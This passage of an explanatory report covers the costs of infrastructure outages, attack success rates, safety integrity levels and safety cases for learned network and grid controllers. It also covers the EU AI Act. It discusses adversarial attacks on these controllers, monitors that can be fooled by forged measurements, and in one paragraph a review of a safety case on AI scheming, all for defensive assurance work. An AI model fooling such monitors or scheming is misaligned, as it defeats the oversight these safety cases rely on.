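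The blackout in Spain and Portugal affected about 60 million people, according to heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and EPRINC (2025), a US energy research foundation, reports seven deaths. Estimates of the financial cost differ more than tenfold. CaixaBank used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate a cost to Spain of nearly €400 million (The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025)). Two days after the blackout, Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, about half of it from lost consumer spending (Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025)). The investment bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion, a range EPRINC also cites.

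These estimates don't include the cost of preventing another blackout. Spain's grid operator says that running the grid more cautiously cost an extra €666 million between May 2025 and March 2026, according to The Olive Press (2026), an English-language newspaper in Spain. That is more than CaixaBank's estimate for the blackout itself.

The cost per unit of undelivered energy is more useful for estimating the cost of a smaller failure. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore it, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. If supply returned at a steady rate, customers went without about 205,000 megawatt-hours, which puts the estimates above at roughly €2 to €22 per kilowatt-hour. A short local outage could cost more or less per unit, depending on whom it affects.

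### The Optus emergency-call outage

The second outage involved far fewer people and a service that carries very little traffic. On 18 September 2025, the Australian mobile operator Optus and its contractor Nokia were upgrading a firewall with a procedure that shut down equipment without redirecting its calls (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*). Ordinary calls went through by another route, but emergency calls did not. The failure lasted almost 14 hours. It did not involve learned control, and the independent review attributed it to at least ten mistakes during the upgrade.

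During the Optus outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect (AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*). The review linked two deaths to the outage, but an earlier government statement, Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, gave three. Chisholm also told senators that the affected calls should have switched to another company's network, as the law requires, but did not.

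Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so it could not see a regional failure, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post that quotes the review at length. The 455 failed calls equal about 0.003% of the 14.6 million calls that Australia's emergency number received in 2025, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) for the annual total. A slice controller could have an excellent average success rate and still fail almost everyone who needed help in one region on one day.

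According to the blog post, an earlier repair may also have contributed. In response to a fault in one phone model, Optus had shortened a timer for emergency calls from 600 seconds to 10 so that phones would retry sooner after a failed call. The review found that this timer was the only significant difference between how Optus's network and its competitors' networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the old setting. An engineer who changes a controller to fix one failure should therefore retest it across the whole operating envelope.

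Money is a poor measure of this harm. The Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, for a theoretical total of about A$251 million. That figure doesn't measure the harm to callers whose calls failed. A risk assessment for an emergency slice should list failed calls and deaths separately from financial losses.

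### From a success rate to a risk

An attack success rate covers only one of the four quantities that determine the expected cost of attacks:

expected cost per year = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × chance that the safeguards then fail × cost of a failure.

The table applies this formula to two systems with the same attack success rate. All the numbers are illustrative, although €500 million is close to the lower estimates for the Iberian blackout.

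| Quantity | Broadband power allocation | Grid switching |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 | 0.1 (one every ten years) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 50% | 1% |
| Cost of a failure | €50 | €500 million |
| Expected cost per year | €5,000 | €100,000 |

The grid faces one ten-thousandth as many attacks as the mobile network and has much better safeguards, but its expected cost is 20 times higher. If adversarial training halved the success rate in both systems, it would save the mobile operator €2,500 a year and the grid operator €50,000. Training that costs €10,000 a year would be worthwhile only for the grid.

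The result depends heavily on quantities that an attack on the policy doesn't measure. If the grid's safeguards fail 10% of the time instead of 1%, the expected cost rises to €1 million a year. Their usual failure rate may also be the wrong figure, because the calculation needs the rate in the situation that the attack creates. In both outages, a safeguard existed but did not work for that kind of failure. If the runtime monitor relies on the same forged measurements as the policy, the safeguards' failure rate could be close to 100%.

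The chance of success must also refer to a whole attack rather than one altered input. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. People are also more likely to attack a system if they expect to succeed or to gain a lot, so publishing a high success rate could make attacks more frequent.

An average can also be misleading when failures are very rare. The grid operator in the table has an average loss of €100,000 a year because it would lose €500 million about once in 5,000 years and nothing in between. It might reasonably pay more than the average to avoid a loss of that size.

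### Safety integrity levels

Engineers often set targets for how frequently a system may fail dangerously, instead of calculating the expected cost of its failures. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level applies to a *safety function*, such as opening a circuit breaker when the current is dangerously high. For functions that run continuously or are needed more than once a year, the targets are as follows.

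| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For functions that the system needs less often, the standard limits the probability that they fail each time they are needed, from 1 in 10 for SIL 1 down to 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4.

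An attack success rate has no unit of time, so it can't be compared with the hourly targets without an attack frequency, which no test of the controller can establish. In the grid example, the operator expects 0.0002 failures a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 3. This result depends mainly on the assumption of one attack every ten years. With one attack a day, the same controller and safeguards would fail about 8 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, too often even for SIL 1.

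An attack success rate differs from the probability of failure per demand, although neither has a unit of time. A demand is a situation in which the safety function has to act, such as a dangerous current, and a crafted input to a power-allocation policy is not one. The success rate also depends on the attack and the budget that the tester chose.

The safety integrity level also applies to the whole safety function, including its sensors, its logic and the equipment that carries out the action. A learned policy is part of that function if it decides when to disconnect a line, but not if a relay protects the line whatever the policy does. In that second case, the relay needs the safety integrity level, and attacks on the policy matter mainly because they could make the relay act more often.

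IEC 61508 also separates random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component, from *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in design or software. Engineers calculate hourly failure rates mainly for random failures and control systematic ones through requirements on how they design, check and test the system. A neural network's weakness to a crafted input is systematic, because the same input produces the same wrong output every time. A second copy of the network therefore gives no protection, and if an operator installs the same weights in 10,000 base stations, one attack may work on all of them at once.

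## What a safety case can claim from adversarial tests

Adversarial tests can find systematic failures, but a result does little to help decide whether to deploy until an engineer states which claim it supports. For example, if one attack fails 500 times, that supports a claim about that attack, but not about every attack with the same budget or about the safety of a whole network.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

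*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result or a proof. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In the two-user example, the claim was that small forgeries could not break the power limit, the evidence was the policy's formula, and the argument was the worst-case arithmetic.

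A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence higher up, which would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. In the two-user example, a defeater would be that the base station runs a newer version of the policy with different weights.

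*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that engineers search for defeaters, partly by building *counter-cases* that argue against the safety case, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that engineers using this method can refute a defeater, reduce it by changing the system or the case, or accept it as a residual risk. If they can't eliminate or reduce a significant doubt, the case fails.

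Adversarial testing is one way to search for defeaters. One successful attack refutes the claim that no attack within the budget can succeed. When an attack fails, the possibility that a better attack would have worked remains as a defeater.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a method called AMLAS-RL for building a safety case while a policy is still in development. It adapts AMLAS, a method for models that learn from labelled examples. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several zones that could damage its load. The method has six stages:

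1. *Safety scoping.* Engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and set its safety requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. *Safety requirements.* Engineers translate these into requirements that the policy's developers can use. The vehicle's policy controls all its movements, so they stay the same.
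3. *Data management.* A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data by acting. Instead of collecting a dataset, the engineers therefore write plans for training, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification. The developers can't see the verification plan.
4. *Model learning.* The developers choose a reward, train the policy and test it.
5. *Model verification.* A separate team checks the policy and looks for situations in which it fails.
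6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the whole system in realistic scenarios and log any failures, including the sequence of states that led to them.

If the policy fails at any stage, the engineers return to an earlier one.

The vehicle narrowly passed its developers' tests. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. The team used another 5,000 runs to estimate the probabilities of moving between simplified states, and a model checker calculated the chance of each outcome from those probabilities.

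| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

In the trials near the obstacle, the vehicle missed the first two requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. This simple search for difficult cases changed only the starting position, yet it revealed a weakness that did not show in the averages over random positions.

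A reviewer could raise several defeaters against the rest of the evidence. The results in the first row are too close to 60% to show whether the true success rate is above or below it. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score at least 60.8% in about one in nine sets of 500 trials, and one with a true rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or less in about a quarter of sets of 250. The second requirement limits the time spent in unsafe zones in each mission, but the team compared the limit with an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 and half the missions would break the limit.

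The model checking adds little independent evidence, because its probabilities come from runs of the same simulated vehicle. The paper also swaps the codes for two outcomes, so the formal properties, as printed, require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and to reach the goal in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but a reviewer would need to see the files to confirm this.

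Imrie and colleagues don't discuss deliberate attackers. Their vehicle relies on 48 range readings, and they treat all of them as correct in their tests. AMLAS-RL could cover attacks without new stages. The description of the surroundings in stage 1 would include who can influence each input, and the requirements in stage 2 would set the performance expected under attack. The verification plan in stage 3 would specify the attacks, their budgets and their computing time. The verification team would carry out the attacks in stage 5, and engineers would repeat the most damaging ones through the real interfaces in stage 6.

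Keeping the verification plan from the developers would be especially useful for adversarial tests, because a separate team could choose attacks the developers hadn't trained against.

### Questions and reusable claims

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) are concerned that affirming claims can reinforce engineers' biases. Under their framework, SAFE-RL, engineers must instead answer 17 questions about readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and give evidence for each answer.

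Unlike AMLAS-RL, SAFE-RL mentions adversaries. One of its questions is whether the system can detect unfamiliar states or adversarial scenarios. Three engineers answered it for their own drone and ground vehicle projects. One would measure how far each observation lies from the training data, and another uses a model of the system's dynamics to detect the adversary. The third said they had no complete answer.

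The first answer could give false confidence. A phone's position shifted by 28 centimetres is no further from the training data than an unaltered one, so a detector of this kind would probably miss Manoj and colleagues' attack on power allocation. To justify a "yes", the engineer would need to test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works. SAFE-RL is a good source of defeaters, but answering its questions doesn't establish whether the system is safe enough.

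Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted safety-case claims, arguments and evidence into types that engineers can reuse. One type, the *envelope-constrained claim*, is that the system is safe within a validated envelope and moves to a safe state when it leaves that envelope. This type suits network control well. They classify adversarial tests as empirical evidence, separate from formal proof, and want engineers to judge all evidence by qualities such as independence, coverage and recency.

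The review found that many safety cases claim a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. A small test also limits what such a comparison can show. In Lee, Zhu and colleagues' own case study, an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts. In a test with 200 synthetic bids, the reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI model and 3.0% without it. That difference is less than half a bid, so the test can show at most that there was no large difference. A claim that a learned scheduler is no worse than a conventional one would need a test of both under the same attacks, but most of the radio studies tested only the learned one.

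### A fragment for a radio scheduler

The following fragment of a safety case is for a learned scheduler that sends data to phones. All the numbers are invented. The top claim is:

*In a cell with at most 16 active users, no honest user with data waiting goes more than 150 milliseconds without a turn, even if an attacker controls two of the phones, knows the scheduler's weights and falsifies the CSI that those phones report.*

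The limit of 16 users is part of the operating envelope, and the description of the attacker is the threat model. An attack succeeds if it makes any honest user wait 100 milliseconds, which triggers the fallback controller.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeaters left |
|---|---|---|
| *Input integrity:* the attacker can change only what her own phones report | A list of everyone who can write to each input, and failed attempts by hired testers to change other inputs | A supplier or employee with write access |
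| *Policy robustness:* the attack succeeds in under 0.6% of operating conditions | 500 attacks in randomly drawn conditions, none successful | A better attack, or an attacker who waits for a bad condition |
| *Monitoring:* the fallback takes over within 4 milliseconds of any user's wait reaching 100 | Code review, and tests that starve a user on purpose | A crash that stops both the monitor and the fallback |
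| *Fallback:* every user gets a turn within 16 milliseconds | Arithmetic, since it serves one user per millisecond in a fixed order | More users than the envelope allows |
| *Version:* the base station runs the software that the engineers tested | A cryptographic check at every start | A fault in the check itself |

The longest possible wait is 100 + 4 + 16 = 120 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The base station holds the waiting data and records when it last served each user, so the monitor doesn't rely on the phones.

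This calculation doesn't depend on the sub-claim about policy robustness. Even if the attack succeeded every time, no honest user would wait more than 120 milliseconds. The adversarial tests therefore don't support the top claim, but they do support a separate claim about how often an attacker can force the network to use the slower fallback.

Suppose conditions in the cell change once a minute, the attacker never stops, and each success keeps the fallback running for ten minutes. If the attack works in at most 0.6% of conditions, it succeeds up to about nine times a day and causes up to about 86 minutes of fallback a day, or 6% of the time. That is well below the 25% at which forced fallback cancelled out the learned policy's gain in the earlier example, so the scheduler passes by that standard.

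This second claim has more serious defeaters. An attacker who finds conditions in which the attack works may be able to recreate them, for example by returning to the same spot at the same time each evening. She may also bring more phones. Tests with two attackers give little assurance against the eight attackers in Le and colleagues' larger simulation.

Some defeaters concern the wording of the top claim. With 47 active users, the longest wait would be 151 milliseconds, so the base station has to enforce the limit of 16 by refusing further connections. An attacker with 16 phones could then occupy every place. The claim would still be true, because it covers only active users, but nobody else in the cell would have service. A jammer could also destroy a transmission, so a user could get a turn without the message being delivered. For a broadband service, the operator might accept both as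 residual risks. For emergency calls, the top claim would have to cover delivered messages and users who are trying to connect.

### The same fragment for grid switching

Suppose an engineer wants to reuse this case for a learned policy that switches lines on a power grid. The new top claim is that, within a stated envelope and with at most four forged readings, no action by the policy causes a customer to lose power.

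| Sub-claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Survives | The cryptographic check works for any file |
| Input integrity | Needs new evidence | The data come from substations, over different equipment |
| Policy robustness | Needs new evidence and a much lower limit | One bad action can affect the grid for hours |
| Monitoring | Needs new evidence | The monitor depends on measurements that an attacker might forge |
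| Fallback | Fails | No simple rule makes every state of the grid safe |

The scheduler's monitor only had to track the base station's own actions, but a grid monitor has to work out the flow on each line. Its engineers must therefore show that enough trustworthy sensors remain to reveal a dangerous state, the observability condition described earlier. They also can't rely on the control room's usual cross-checks, which can miss forgeries of up to 10%.

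The limit on successful attacks must also change. With 288 decisions a day, an attack that worked in 0.6% of conditions could cause about 1.7 bad decisions a day if the attacker never stopped. To support a limit of one bad decision in ten years, the testers would need about three million attacks without a success, and even then they couldn't compare the result directly with a safety integrity level.

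The failure of the fallback claim matters most because, without a fallback that works in every state, the top claim depends on the policy's own robustness, for which the evidence is weakest. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a similar objection about a very different kind of AI system. It draws on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that tests of a black-box model's behaviour can't by themselves justify a high-criticality deployment.

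The engineer could narrow the claim instead. For example, the policy might act only when a trusted simulation shows that the grid would survive both the action and the loss of any one line afterwards. That claim would need evidence that the simulation starts from true measurements. Or the policy might only advise a dispatcher, in which case the engineer would need to test how dispatchers respond to forged data on their screens. Either version would capture less of the benefit of automation, but the claim would depend less on every tested attack having failed.

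### When the evidence expires

Security evidence can become outdated even if the system doesn't change, because attackers learn new methods. By contrast, a steel beam that passed a load test last year is probably still sound if nobody has altered or overloaded it. In O-RAN, the evidence for the distillation defence lasted about a year. Researchers also develop attacks for new targets. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), for example, presents an attack on controllers trained with safety in mind.

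Retraining threatens the evidence more directly, because the scheduler's engineers would need to redesign the attacks on the policy for the new weights and run them again. If each attack takes ten minutes, 500 of them take about three and a half days on one machine, so an operator who retrains every night needs several machines or less frequent releases. If a policy keeps learning in service, its weights are never quite the ones the engineers tested, so its safety case has to rest on the monitor and fallback, or on limits that hold for any weights.

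A software update can invalidate other parts of the case without changing the policy. For example, a new interface might let another application write to the database, which would undermine the claim about input integrity. An update that delays the monitor by 40 milliseconds would raise the longest wait from 120 to 160 milliseconds and make the top claim false. The engineers can limit retesting if they have recorded which evidence supports which claim. For the delayed monitor, they would have to recalculate the longest wait but may not need to run new attacks on the policy.

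Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a pattern for such changes whose top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. Its evidence includes a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version and operational measurements that must stay within preset limits. In their review, at most about a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring and governance in operation. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording, for each defeater, the system version in which it was found, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a new assessment.

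The operator also needs a rule, written before deployment, for when to withdraw the case and return to the conventional controller. For the scheduler, the operator could withdraw it if:

- anybody demonstrates a successful attack within the threat model that occurs more often than the case allows;
- the policy, its inputs, the monitor or the fallback changes before the engineers have repeated the relevant tests;
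- six months pass without a new search by people who know the latest attacks;
- the fallback takes over four or more times in a month, when the operator expected one.

The last condition allows for some chance variation. If switches happen independently and average one a month, four or more will occur in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four years. A lower threshold would detect a real problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The operator would also have to calculate the threshold for a whole network, because 10,000 base stations with the same rule would produce about 190 false alarms a month.

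Withdrawing the case means switching off the learned policy, so operators have to keep the conventional controller in working order. If the policy has let grid operators run lines closer to their limits, they may also need time to restore the old margins. The withdrawal rule should therefore take effect before the situation becomes urgent.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property.

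The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary, they exclude systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. Authorities must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity under a separate directive, so the same policy could be high-risk at one company and not at another. The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

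In the draft's examples, given on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, systems that optimise a digital network or predict its load are not high-risk, but a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is. A scheduler or power-allocation policy for ordinary broadband would therefore probably not be high-risk. A controller that reserves capacity for emergency calls is harder to classify, because it protects people rather than the network's equipment.

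The draft's examples for electricity don't include a policy that switches lines. Detecting anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability, but not if the anomalies are for a human operator to check. The two uses could be hard to tell apart in a control room. The draft also excludes systems that forecast imbalances between supply and demand, while acknowledging that their errors could affect grid stability. Classification depends on the stated purpose. A policy intended to prevent dangerous overloads would probably be high-risk, but the same policy might not be if it were intended to cut the grid's running costs, even though a crafted input could cause the same blackout in both cases.

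The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the binding text on robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, and must deal with harmful feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

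Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires protection against crafted inputs where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe an adversarial test, a perturbation budget or a maximum success rate. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte et al., finds shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help with the development of standards and measurement methods. The *Article 15* guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions as a way to demonstrate compliance, but this is the institute's interpretation. In practice, without attacking the system, a provider would struggle to show that a measure against crafted inputs works.

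The duties for critical infrastructure don't apply until 2 December 2027, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private grid operator that installs a policy in November 2027 and retrains it the following year would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Whatever the legal answer, attack results from before the retraining would no longer be valid engineering evidence for the retrained policy.

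### Standards and guidance

Several other documents apply to these systems but are not laws in themselves. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. Its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but is voluntary unless a contract or regulation refers to it. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, and the O-RAN security specifications are voluntary on the same terms. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners also offer non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes.

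An operator who relies on a security standard should check which sub-claim the standard's tests support. A *penetration test*, in which hired testers try to break into a system, can show whether an outsider could gain write access to a controller's database. That is evidence about input integrity, not about what the policy would do with false data. An adversarial test of the policy supplies the second kind of evidence, but it can't show how likely a break-in is. An operator who wants both kinds from a supplier can write both tests into the contract, with the threat model, the perturbation budget and the events that require a retest.
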